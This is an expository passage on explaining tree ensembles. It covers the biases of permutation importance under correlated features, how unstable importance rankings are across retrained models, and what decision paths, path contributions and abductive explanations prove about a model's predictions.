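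Importance scores also have no natural cut-off between useful and useless features. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Alzheimer's disease that kept the 15 highest-scoring of 130 biomarkers. That rule selects 15 biomarkers even if none of them is related to the disease. The paper's own method adds a shuffled copy of every feature, trains the forest many times with new shuffles, and measures how often the copy's score matches the original's typical score. It shuffles whole rows, so the copies are correlated with one another in the same way as the originals.

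### When features are correlated

Shuffling a column breaks its connection with every other column as well as with the outcome. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Some features are calculated from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives the example of a density computed from the size, width and length of an image. After shuffling, the density no longer agrees with those measurements.

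The model's errors on such inputs can make a useless feature look useful. Suppose default depends only on income, and savings rise closely with income. Among real applicants, a tree can separate rich from poor about equally well by testing either feature. Shuffling savings creates rich applicants with no savings, and the trees that test savings treat them as poor. Accuracy falls, so savings gets a positive score, although the model's dependence on savings matters mainly for the unrealistic applicants that shuffling creates.

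Hooker and Mentch showed this with an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had the same weight, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct.

Correlation can also lower a feature's score when another feature can replace it. Suppose the bank records both monthly and annual income. These features are collinear, meaning they are so strongly correlated that a model can use either one. In a forest of 100 trees, 40 test monthly income and 60 test annual income, and each tree votes for default below the same level of pay. Shuffling monthly income changes at most 40 votes, so it never changes a decision, and its importance is zero. Shuffling annual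 income can change 60 votes, so the forest loses all the accuracy it had gained from income. The two features hold the same information, and a different random seed might have reversed their scores.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, found a milder case in a dataset of wheat seeds. Seed compactness had an importance near zero, although it helps to distinguish the varieties when used alone. It is calculated from the seed's area and perimeter, which were also in the data.

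### Recent corrections for correlation

Many corrections restrict the shuffling. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values for the features correlated with it. *TRIP* (2025) adds a statistical test that identifies when impossible inputs have probably inflated the ordinary scores, so that an analyst knows when to switch methods.

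*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict. The method converts each feature to a bell-curve scale, predicts it from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors, and converts the result back. If the features' dependence has a particular form (a Gaussian copula), the new inputs provably follow the same distribution as the real ones.

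The correction matters most for models that make extreme predictions outside the range of their training data. In a regression model of Boston house prices, it reduced one feature's score from about 220 to 0.72. The scores of a random forest on the same data changed much less, probably because a regression forest predicts averages of training labels, so its predictions stay within the range of real prices even for houses that couldn't exist.

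Restricted shuffling also changes what the score measures. Borgonovo and colleagues reused Hooker and Mentch's ten features and calculated the correct scores for the true formula. The first feature scores 0.167 when it is independent of the second, but only 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. In the correlated case, a third feature with the same weight scores 0.176. The first feature's score falls, even though the formula is unchanged, because the second feature already supplies most of what the first could add.

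Conditional permutation estimates the same quantity as removing a feature and retraining the model. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) therefore argues that it underestimates the importance of correlated features. The paper proposes a score based on accumulated local effects, which are calculated by changing a feature in small steps near its real values and adding up the changes in the prediction.

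Zhou and colleagues take the opposite approach to restricted shuffling. To score a feature, they remove all the features correlated with it, then train one forest with the feature and one without it. In a heart disease dataset, this raised the importance of age and sex from near zero to substantial. The main evidence that the new scores are better is that they agree with medical knowledge, which makes them plausible but doesn't test them against known answers.

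For the bank's two income columns, ordinary permutation gives one column zero importance and the other full importance. Conditional permutation gives both zero, because applicants with the same annual income also have the same monthly income. If each column is scored after removing the other and retraining, both get full importance. The three methods measure different things, and only the first two describe the forest the bank actually uses. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, a simulation study from 2010, concludes that whether the higher scores of correlated features count as a bias depends on the application. In genetics, for instance, they may help locate the variant responsible for a disease.

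### What a corrected score supports

Once impossible inputs have been dealt with, a clearly positive score on held-out data is good evidence that a feature helps the model predict data similar to the held-out set. Held-out loans from the same months include the dishonest broker's forged payslips, so the application channel does help predict these loans and correctly gets a high score. A feature that reveals the answer would also score highly.

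A model can still use a feature whose corrected score is near zero. The random numbers in the Titanic forest scored about zero on the test passengers, but the forest still split on them, so changing a passenger's random number could change the prediction. The uncorrected score or the split count is more useful for checking whether noise might affect an applicant's loan decision.

Permutation importance also wouldn't reveal the bank's odd refusals of 23-year-olds. If these refusals affect one held-out applicant in a thousand, both before and after shuffling, removing them would change each of the two accuracies by at most 0.1 percentage points. Income's score is the difference between those accuracies, so it would change by at most 0.2 points. That is two applicants in a thousand held-out loans, and reshuffling the income column could easily change the score by more.

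## Does the importance ranking survive retraining?

Each score described so far comes from one trained model. Banks retrain their models regularly, and training usually involves random choices, such as which rows and features each tree can use. If salary ranks first one quarter and fourth the next on nearly the same loans, it is unclear what the earlier ranking established.

### Two accurate models, two opposite rankings

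Suppose the bank records each applicant's stated salary and average monthly deposits, and the two are strongly correlated. Model A predicts default when salary is below a threshold and never tests deposits. Model B predicts default when deposits are below a threshold and never tests salary. On 1,000 held-out loans, the models make the same prediction for 960, and 830 of those predictions are right. They disagree on the other 40, so one model is right on each loan. If each model is right on 20 of them, both have an accuracy of 85%.

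Salary ranks first in Model A and deposits rank first in Model B. Each ranking correctly describes its model. The two possible splits reduce impurity by almost the same amount, so a slightly different sample of loans can change which model the bank gets.

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is below a chosen limit.

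Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, tested SHAP on a problem where the right answer was known. The outcome depended on two correlated features in exactly the same way, on a third feature separately, and not at all on a fourth. They trained five neural networks, all with small test errors, and used SHAP to explain one prediction for a case where the two matching features had the same value. The second feature scored higher than the first in four networks, and the first scored higher in the other, which had the second-lowest error of the five. Averaging the five explanations gave the matching features scores of 3.90 and 4.65, which still ranks one above the other even though the outcome depends on both equally.

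### First-mover bias in boosted trees

Boosting may make the problem worse, because each tree depends on the ones before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose a mechanism in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. When the first tree splits on salary, it removes part of the pattern that salary and deposits share. The remaining errors slightly favour salary, so later trees choose it more often. Over hundreds of trees, importance concentrates on whichever feature happened to be chosen first. A random forest avoids this because its trees grow independently.

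The paper's algebra supports only part of this account. In its worked example, the outcome is feature A plus noise, and feature B has a correlation of ρ with A. Both features have a variance of 1. Each boosting step fits one feature to the remaining error by linear regression and adds a fraction η of the fit to the model. After a first step on A, the remaining error is (1 − η)A plus noise, and the gains available at the next step are

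Gain(A) = (1 − η)² and Gain(B) = ρ²(1 − η)².

A's gain is 1/ρ² times B's, or about 1.23 times when ρ is 0.9. But the ratio was the same before the first step, because A produces the outcome and B is only correlated with it. The example therefore doesn't show that being chosen first gives a feature an advantage.

If features A and B contribute equally to the outcome, choosing one first in linear boosting makes the other slightly more useful at the next step. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, a step on A reduces A's covariance with the error to 90% of its starting value and B's to 91%, so the next step chooses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that linear boosting alternates between equal features. They suggest three reasons why real boosted trees behave differently: splits use thresholds, the feature at the root affects which features are useful below it, and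 many models allow each tree only a random subset of the features.

The better evidence comes from an experiment by Caraker and colleagues. They simulated data with a group of five equally important features, correlated at 0.9, and measured how much of the group's importance went to its top-ranked feature. This share grew steadily as they added trees to a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged their importance scores.

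### How much the rankings change

Their main experiment used 5,000 cases and 50 features in ten groups of five. Features within a group were correlated and contributed equally to a numerical outcome. In each of 50 repetitions, the researchers drew new data, retrained the models and ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values. They defined stability as the average rank correlation between repetitions, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

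| What they ranked | No correlation | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, the best of 30 tuned | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One very large model (about 15,000 trees) | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average of 30 models with different random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

DASH, the researchers' own averaging method, trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. It was no more stable here than averaging models that differ only in random seed, which suggests that the independence of the models matters more than how one selects them.

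Correlated features explain only part of the very large model's poor result. It trailed DASH by 0.018 when the features were uncorrelated and by 0.039 at a correlation of 0.9. Its predictions were also less accurate.

The differences in the table look small partly because the ten groups differed widely in importance, so even an unstable method could put most of the 50 features in roughly the right order. Agreement on the top five features varied much more. At a correlation of 0.9, it was 0.86 for DASH, about 0.55 for the tuned model and 0.43 for the very large one.

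The largest effect was on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Many of them, such as radius, perimeter and area, describe nearly the same thing, and 21 pairs have correlations above 0.9. This time the data stayed fixed and only the models changed. The tuned model had a stability of 0.376, and DASH had 0.925. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of the best of 30 lowered stability to 0.339, because the winning settings differed so much between repetitions. The 0.376 therefore reflects repeated tuning as well as new random seeds. Averaging over seeds alone gave 0.862.

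A single random forest reached 0.922 on the same data, presumably because it already averages over independent trees. A forest may therefore be better for a user who wants a stable ranking from the model they actually use. On the simulated data, however, the forest's predictions were much less accurate than the tuned boosted model's, and its top five features agreed less often. On California house prices, with only eight features and milder correlations, the tuned model was already stable at 0.969. DASH reached 0.978, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

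*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found that the top of the ranking was more stable than the rest. Across 190 pairs of training runs with 47 features, the full rankings of the tree ensembles had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.79. The correlations weren't higher mainly because features with almost no importance kept changing places. The study compared top-five lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists that share four features score 0.67. The average similarity was 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.44 between different types of model.

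### The impossibility theorem

A better importance measure cannot remove the conflict between Model A and Model B. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, state this as a theorem about three properties that a ranking might have:

- **Faithful:** it never puts one feature above another that the model scores higher.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model in the class.
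- **Complete:** for any two features, it puts one above the other.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a collinear group, one model in the class scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. If it holds, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model.

Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must put either salary or deposits higher. If it puts salary higher, it must do so for Model B as well, because it is stable. But Model B gives deposits the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to Model B, which contradicts the assumption. If the ranking puts deposits higher, the same argument applies to Model A.

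The paper's definition of faithfulness is stronger than the one above because it requires the feature with the higher score to rank higher. Under this definition, salary must rank first for Model A and deposits must rank first for Model B, so faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. Ranking the two features as tied avoids this conflict only under the weaker definition.

The theorem adds little to its assumption. Caraker and colleagues say in an appendix that a fixed ranking trivially can't agree with models that disagree with each other. The practical question is when retraining produces such models.

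Retraining can reverse the importance ranking of two features if they play the same role in the data. Suppose swapping the salary and deposits columns would leave the population of loans statistically unchanged. Then swapping the two features in every test of a model that relies more on salary gives an equally accurate model that relies more on deposits. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, each order is equally likely.

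Real features are rarely so symmetrical, and their ranking can be stable even when they are highly correlated. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable over retraining because age contributed about three times as much. In the breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance changed order in 48% of comparisons.

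For retraining to test the ranking, something must also vary between runs. XGBoost gave identical rankings in 50 runs on the same data when random sampling of rows and features was switched off. Training on different subsets of the rows made the rankings unstable again, even with a fixed seed.

### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the stated assumptions. The impossibility theorem depends only on the Rashomon property. Other results also depend on assumptions about how boosting behaves. Checking in Lean exposed two contradictions in an early version of those assumptions.

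One of these results concerns how unevenly a boosted model divides credit between equally useful features. The paper assumes that after T trees, the feature chosen first has T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each other feature in its group has (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). The informal reason is that once the model has used the first feature, only the part of another feature that the first doesn't predict is still useful, and that part has a variance of 1 − ρ². If importance is also proportional to the number of splits, then

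importance of the first feature / importance of another = 1/(1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The Lean proof establishes that the ratio follows from the assumptions, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. When Caraker and colleagues counted splits in XGBoost models at this correlation, the ratio was about 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3, 1.9 for depth 6 and 2.5 for depth 10. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. For shallow trees, they propose replacing ρ² with αρ², which gives a ratio of 1.9 for single-split trees when α is about 0.6.

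For random forests, they argue informally that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Equally useful features should therefore have nearly equal scores in a large forest. Their order could still change between forests, because even a tiny difference in score determines which ranks higher.

### How common unstable rankings are

To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at pairs of features with correlations above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of its models ranked any such pair in the opposite order from most of them. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

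A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. The survey therefore doesn't show that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair whose true rate of disagreement is just over 10%. But by the paper's calculation, a pair with a true rate of only 5% still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold by luck. A dataset with 30 such independent pairs would have about a 90% chance of being counted as unstable, even though none of them had a true rate above 10%. This may explain some of the difference between small and large datasets.

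Permutation importance was even less stable than SHAP values on the breast cancer data. 91% of all feature pairs were unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP values. Explanations of individual decisions can also change from one model to another. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, 43% of the refused applicants had a main reason for refusal that depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

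### What instability means for verification

If the bank uses Model A, it can correctly say that the model's decisions depend on salary and not directly on deposits, since deposits have a split count of zero. Model B doesn't make this false, because a claim about one model doesn't need a ranking that is stable across models. Caraker and colleagues make the same distinction. Their theorem is about the Rashomon set, and a fixed training procedure with a fixed seed still gives a reproducible ranking.

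A claim about the world is more vulnerable to retraining. If the bank concludes from Model A that salary predicts default better than deposits do, Model B is equally good evidence for the opposite. Retraining is a useful check because the claim can fail it. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since all the retrained models learn from the same loans. The dishonest broker's loans, for example, could put the application channel near the top in every model.

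Averaging over models makes the ranking more stable, but the averaged ranking no longer describes the deployed model. The average of Models A and B gives salary and deposits equal importance, even though changing deposits never changes Model A's decisions. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend using the average to audit the deployed model and recording both rankings. Where the two differ, the deployed model's order may be due to chance in training.

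The average can also be less accurate than a single model about which feature produces the outcome. In another simulation, one feature produced the outcome and a second was only correlated with the first, at 0.9. The tuned model assigned the second feature 6.8% of the importance, and DASH assigned it 8.9%, because some of the models in the average had used it as a substitute. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH's figure rose to 17.3%. The two features ranked in the same order in every repetition, so the stability score did not reveal the error.

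When two features are close in importance, a reliable order can take a great many models. Let Δ be the average difference between their scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Caraker and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance of a wrong order below 5% takes about

M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

models. For the two breast cancer measurements that changed order 48% of the time, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. With averages of 25 models, the order still changed in 30% of comparisons.

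In such cases, Laberge and colleagues keep only the comparisons on which every model whose error is within a set limit agrees. In their example, both matching features rank above the third, which ranks above the fourth, but neither matching feature ranks above the other. A looser error limit admits more models and leaves fewer comparisons on which they all agree. The method works for random forests and some simpler models. For the bank, it might support the claim that salary and deposits both matter more than the purpose of the loan.

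Even if the ranking never changed, the bank would have to check the income rule again for each new model, because retraining could still move the thresholds.

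## What does a decision path establish, in one tree and in many?

A decision path is the sequence of tests that an input goes through from the root of a tree to a leaf. It explains what the model did with that one input, whereas an importance ranking describes the whole model. A loan officer can read a path out to an applicant, such as "income of at least 30,000, debt above 20,000, income below 50,000, application refused."

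### What a path proves in a single tree

In a single tree, a path is a proof. If R is the set of tests on a path that ends in class c, then

for every input x: if x passes every test in R, the tree predicts c.

This is true even of inputs unlike anything in the training data, because the tree only applies its tests. The loan officer's path therefore determines the decision for every applicant with an income from 30,000 up to 50,000 and a debt above 20,000, whatever their age.

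One path leaves the rest of the input space open, but a small tree has few paths. Suppose the bank's whole model has these four:

| Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30,000 | Any | Refuse |
| 30,000 to just under 50,000 | Above 20,000 | Refuse |
| 50,000 or more | Above 20,000 | Approve |
| 30,000 or more | 20,000 or less | Approve |

Every applicant fits exactly one row, so a reader can check the income rule by eye. As income rises, the decision changes once, from refusal to approval, at 30,000 for debts up to 20,000 and at 50,000 for larger debts. A rise in income never turns an approval into a refusal, so the rule holds for every possible applicant.

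In practice, decision trees vary in how readable they are. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to a depth of 6, which allows at most 64 paths when each test has two outcomes. ITI grew deeper trees. On a lending dataset with nine features, the Interpretable AI tree had an accuracy of 73% and 23 paths, which a person could read in a few minutes. The ITI tree had 254 paths but an accuracy of only 65%. On a letter recognition dataset, the ITI tree had 2,429 paths.

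### Tests that the decision doesn't need

A path lists enough conditions to guarantee the prediction, but it may list more than enough. Izza and colleagues show this with a function of four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when

(x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>) or (x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>4</sub>).

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a job and a deposit, or a guarantor and collateral. An applicant has everything except a deposit, which makes the input (1, 0, 1, 1). The tree tests for a job first, and the applicant's path is:

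job = yes, deposit = no, guarantor = yes, collateral = yes → approve.

The guarantor and the collateral are sufficient for approval. The tree would still approve this applicant if they had no job or if they had a deposit. Yet the path lists the missing deposit among the conditions for approval, which wrongly implies that it helped.

Removing any of the tree's nodes would make it wrong for some applicants, so the extra tests don't mean that it is badly built. It has to rule out the first pair of conditions before it can rely on the second. The number of extra tests grows without limit as more pairs of features are added to the function. With 20 features, some inputs have a path of 20 tests when two would be enough.

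A path can also leave out a reason that would have been sufficient. If an applicant has a job, a deposit, a guarantor and collateral, the tree tests only for the job and the deposit before approving the loan. The guarantor and the collateral would have secured the loan even without the job, but the path doesn't show this, so the applicant might wrongly conclude that losing the job would have meant a refusal.

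Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if one of its tests can be dropped and the rest still guarantee the prediction. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees. These paths covered an average of 20.1% and 37.7% of the input space, respectively. The highest figures for a single tree were 89% and 98%.

An ITI tree for filtering spam was one of the trees whose redundant paths covered 98% of the possible combinations of feature values. Of its 72 paths, 76% were redundant, and on average a quarter of the tests on those paths were unnecessary. The coverage figures weight every combination equally, so the redundant paths might apply to more or less than 98% of real emails.

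Better training doesn't remove the problem. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found redundant paths in trees that other researchers had proved optimal, and in examples from textbooks. They also proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundant paths.

Shortening a path is easy. A test is unnecessary if, once it is removed, every path that ends in a different class still contradicts one of the remaining tests, because no input can then satisfy those tests and reach another class. In the loan example, four paths end in refusal, and each requires either no guarantor or no collateral. An applicant who has both can't follow any of them, so the tests for a job and a deposit can go. The guarantor test has to stay, because removing it makes one of the four paths possible again. The same is true of the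 collateral test.

Removing the redundant tests from one path takes time proportional to at most the square of the number of nodes. In the 2020 experiments, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one. The shortened path is still a proof, and it covers more cases. The original four tests cover one of the 16 possible kinds of applicant, while "guarantor and collateral" covers four.

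### One path in every tree

In an ensemble, an input follows one path in every tree, and each path guarantees only that tree's vote or score. Izza and colleagues (2026) give an example with three trees that classify iris flowers by majority vote. For one flower, the first tree votes for the species versicolor because the sepals are longer than 5.55 cm and the petals are no wider than 1.55 cm. The other two trees vote for setosa, so the forest predicts setosa. Using the first tree's path to explain that prediction would give reasons for the wrong species.

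All the paths together guarantee the ensemble's prediction for every input in the box where they overlap, but that box may hold few other inputs. A forest of 100 trees with a depth of 6 can apply up to 600 tests to one applicant. If those tests narrow each of ten features to a tenth of its range, the box takes up one ten-billionth of the input space. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that nearly every occupied box held a single example, which suggests that such narrow boxes are normal. The full set of paths may therefore prove little beyond the prediction the bank already had for that applicant.

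### Path contributions

One way to condense hundreds of paths is to add up how much each feature moved the output along the way. Every node has an average output, calculated from the training examples that reached it. As an input moves down the tree, this average changes at each step, and the method credits the change to the feature tested there. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, sets out the formula. If m(t) is the average output at node t, the path contribution of feature j for input x is

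φ<sub>j</sub>(x) = Σ<sub>t on x's path, t tests j</sub> [m(next node on the path) − m(t)].

The tree's output is the average at the root plus the contributions of all the features. The method averages these contributions over the trees in a random forest and adds them up in a boosted model. It is also called the Saabas method, after the developer who proposed it.

Loecher gives the example of a tree that predicts house prices in thousands of dollars. The average price at the root is 22.60. For one house, the number of rooms lowers the prediction by 2.64, the social status of the neighbourhood by 5.04 and air pollution by 1.96, which leaves about 12.95. Unlike an importance score, a path contribution has a sign, which shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction for that house.

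The size of a contribution is harder to interpret. The two Fever and Cough models from the discussion of impurity-based importance show why. For a patient with both symptoms, the calculation is:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average output at the root | 20 | 25 |
| First test | Fever: 20 to 40, so +20 | Cough: 25 to 50, so +25 |
| Second test | Cough: 40 to 80, so +40 | Fever: 50 to 90, so +40 |
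| Output | 80 | 90 |

Model B relies more on Cough than Model A does, but Cough's contribution falls from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B. Fever has the same effect in both models, but its contribution doubles from 20 to 40. Loecher repeats Lundberg and colleagues' general criticism from 2020 that path contributions depend on how far from the root the tree tests a feature.

As with gain, the feature tested later gets most of the credit for a joint effect, because the first test raises the average only part of the way.

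The imbalance grows with the number of conditions. Suppose a model outputs 80 for patients who have all four symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and that each symptom independently affects half the patients. For a patient with all four, the average output is 5 at the root, then 10, 20, 40 and 80 after the four tests, so the contributions are 5, 10, 20 and 40. The symptoms play the same role in the model, but the last one tested gets eight times as much credit as the first.

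Like importance scores, contributions can differ between trees with identical outputs. In the version of Model B that tests Fever first, Fever gets +20 and Cough +45, instead of +40 and +25.

The training data also affect how much each feature contributes along a path. In Model A, half the patients have a fever and half of those also have a cough. If instead 80% of the patients with a fever had a cough, and the tests and leaf values stayed the same, the averages along the path would be 32, 64 and 80, so Fever would get +32 and Cough +16. The order of the two features would reverse, although the model would make the same prediction for every patient.

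A contribution also does not measure how much the output would change without the symptom. In Model A, Fever contributes +20 for a patient with both symptoms, but if that patient had no fever, the output would fall from 80 to 0.

Like impurity-based importance, path contributions can be large for useless features. In a forest that Loecher trained on the Titanic data, the passenger number received sizeable contributions even after Loecher shuffled the numbers.

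The bias towards late tests may be milder in practice than in these small examples. Loecher mentions later work with a co-author that found very high correlations between path contributions and SHAP values, which treat all orders of the features alike. But even unbiased contributions would divide up the output for one input without guaranteeing anything about any other input.

### Abductive explanations

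An abductive explanation provides the same guarantee for a whole ensemble that a path provides for a single tree. It uses the fact that many tests could go the other way without changing the decision. If 80 of 100 trees vote to approve a loan, 29 of them could switch and the loan would still be approved, 51 to 49.

Let κ(x) be the class that the ensemble predicts for input x, and let v be a particular input with κ(v) = c. A set X of features is sufficient for this prediction if

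for every input x: if x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

The set X is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no member can be dropped, meaning that for each feature in X, some input matches v on all the other members of X but gets a different class.

*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that readers can check by hand. It uses the six-tree iris model described earlier, which has two trees for each species. The flower's sepals are 5.1 cm long and 3.5 cm wide, and its petals are 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide. The model's scores are 0.72284 for setosa, −0.40355 for versicolor and −0.41645 for virginica, so it predicts setosa.

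Now keep the petal length at 1.4 and let the other three measurements take any values.

- **Setosa:** both trees test only petal length, so the score stays at 0.42762 + 0.29522 = 0.72284.
- **Virginica:** both trees first test whether the petal length is below 4.75. It is, and they test nothing else on that side, so the score stays at −0.41645.
- **Versicolor:** the score can change. The highest leaf that the flower can reach is 0.36131 in one tree and 0.27994 in the other, for a total of 0.64125.

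Setosa wins by about 0.08 even in the worst case, so petal length alone is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if it rises to 5 while the other measurements stay the same, the model predicts virginica. The set containing just petal length is therefore the only abductive explanation for this prediction.

To pass every test on the six paths that the flower follows, an input must have a petal length below 2.45 and a sepal width of at least 2.95. The abductive explanation shows that the sepal width condition isn't needed.

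The result also holds for some petal lengths other than 1.4 cm. The lowest petal-length threshold in any of the trees is 2.45 cm, and the model treats all values below it alike. The calculation therefore proves that the model classifies every flower with petals shorter than 2.45 cm as setosa, whatever its other measurements. Establishing whether all such flowers really are setosa would require botanical evidence.

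### What the guarantee covers

For the 23-year-old whom the bank refused at an income of 62,000, the abductive explanation might consist of age and income. That would prove that the bank refuses every 23-year-old with this income, even one with no debt. A loan officer might find this odd and investigate. But the explanation doesn't compare 62,000 with 60,000, so it doesn't show that a lower income would have led to approval. The bank would also have to choose this applicant's refusal as one to explain.

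One prediction can have several abductive explanations. The applicant with a job, a deposit, a guarantor and collateral has two. One consists of the job and the deposit, and the other of the guarantor and the collateral. A feature that is missing from one explanation may be part of another. If race is missing from an explanation of a refusal, the model would refuse this applicant, and anyone else with the same values for the features in that explanation, whatever their race. Race may still affect the model's decisions about other applicants.

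"Every input" includes inputs that couldn't exist. Suppose the bank's model uses both monthly and annual income. An explanation that fixes only annual income must also hold for an impossible applicant who earns 60,000 a year and nothing each month. If that combination would change the decision, the explanation must include monthly income too. Adding the known relation between the two columns as a constraint would rule out these cases and might shorten the explanation.

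### How a solver finds an explanation

Trying every possible input would take too long, so practical methods turn the ensemble into a logical formula and use a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. The formula has a yes-or-no variable for each threshold, such as "petal length is below 2.45", and one for each leaf. Other parts of the formula keep the variables consistent, for instance by requiring that a petal length below 2.45 is also below 3.

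The procedure in the Izza and colleagues paper of 2026 starts with all the input's feature values fixed and then goes through the features one at a time:

1. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
2. Search for an input that matches the values still fixed but gets a different class.
3. If there is one, fix the feature again, because the guarantee needs it. If there is none, leave the feature free.

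The features that are still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation. Its length can depend on the order in which the procedure tries to free features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x<sub>1</sub> is true or if x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are both true, and all three are true in the input. Freeing x<sub>1</sub> first leads to an explanation made up of x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>, while freeing x<sub>2</sub> first leads to x<sub>1</sub> alone. No feature can be dropped from either explanation.

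Boosted trees make step 2 harder because their leaves hold fractional scores instead of whole votes. The 2022 method by Ignatiev and colleagues uses a MaxSAT solver, which finds the best solution instead of any solution. For each rival class, it maximises the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. If the maximum is negative for every rival, none of them can win and the guarantee holds. In the iris example, the maximum for versicolor is 0.64125 − 0.72284, or about −0.08. The solver can save time by stopping once it has established whether the maximum is negative.

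### Running times and sizes

The 2026 experiments ran on a laptop with a dual-core processor and 8 GB of memory. They covered forests of 100 trees on 31 public datasets, with majority voting and maximum depths between 3 and 6. On 29 of the datasets, computing an abductive explanation took less than a second on average. The table shows some of the results, including those for contrastive explanations, which are sets of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the other features stay fixed. Again, no feature can be dropped from the set.

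| Dataset | Features | Average size, abductive | Average time (seconds) | Average size, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| banknote | 4 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| heart-c | 13 | 6.0 | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| vowel | 13 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 2.1 |
| spambase | 57 | 18.2 | 0.11 | 3.8 |
| karhunen | 64 | 35.2 | 2.78 | 10.6 |
| sonar | 60 | 36.0 | 0.09 | 7.0 |

An explanation's size is a bigger obstacle here than the time it takes to compute. An explanation with two features is easy to read, but one that fixes 36 sonar readings is nearly as hard to understand as the original input. It is still a valid proof that a computer can use, but it won't help a person decide whether the model's reasoning is sensible.

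The contrastive explanations are much shorter, and they answer the question a refused applicant is likely to ask. For the applicant with a job, a guarantor and collateral but no deposit, losing either the guarantor or the collateral would reverse the approval, so each of these two features is a contrastive explanation by itself. Every abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could reverse the prediction without changing any of the values that were supposed to guarantee it.

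Boosted trees took longer. With 50 trees per class and depths of at most 3 or 4, the MaxSAT method took 3.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds in the slowest case. An earlier method based on a different kind of solver took 16.7 seconds on average and almost 25 minutes in the slowest case.

Izza and colleagues recommend their approach for up to 100 trees per class, with a depth of up to 6. The formula grows so quickly with depth that they consider it unworkable from a depth of about 8 to 10. That may rule out forests trained with scikit-learn's default settings, which don't limit depth.

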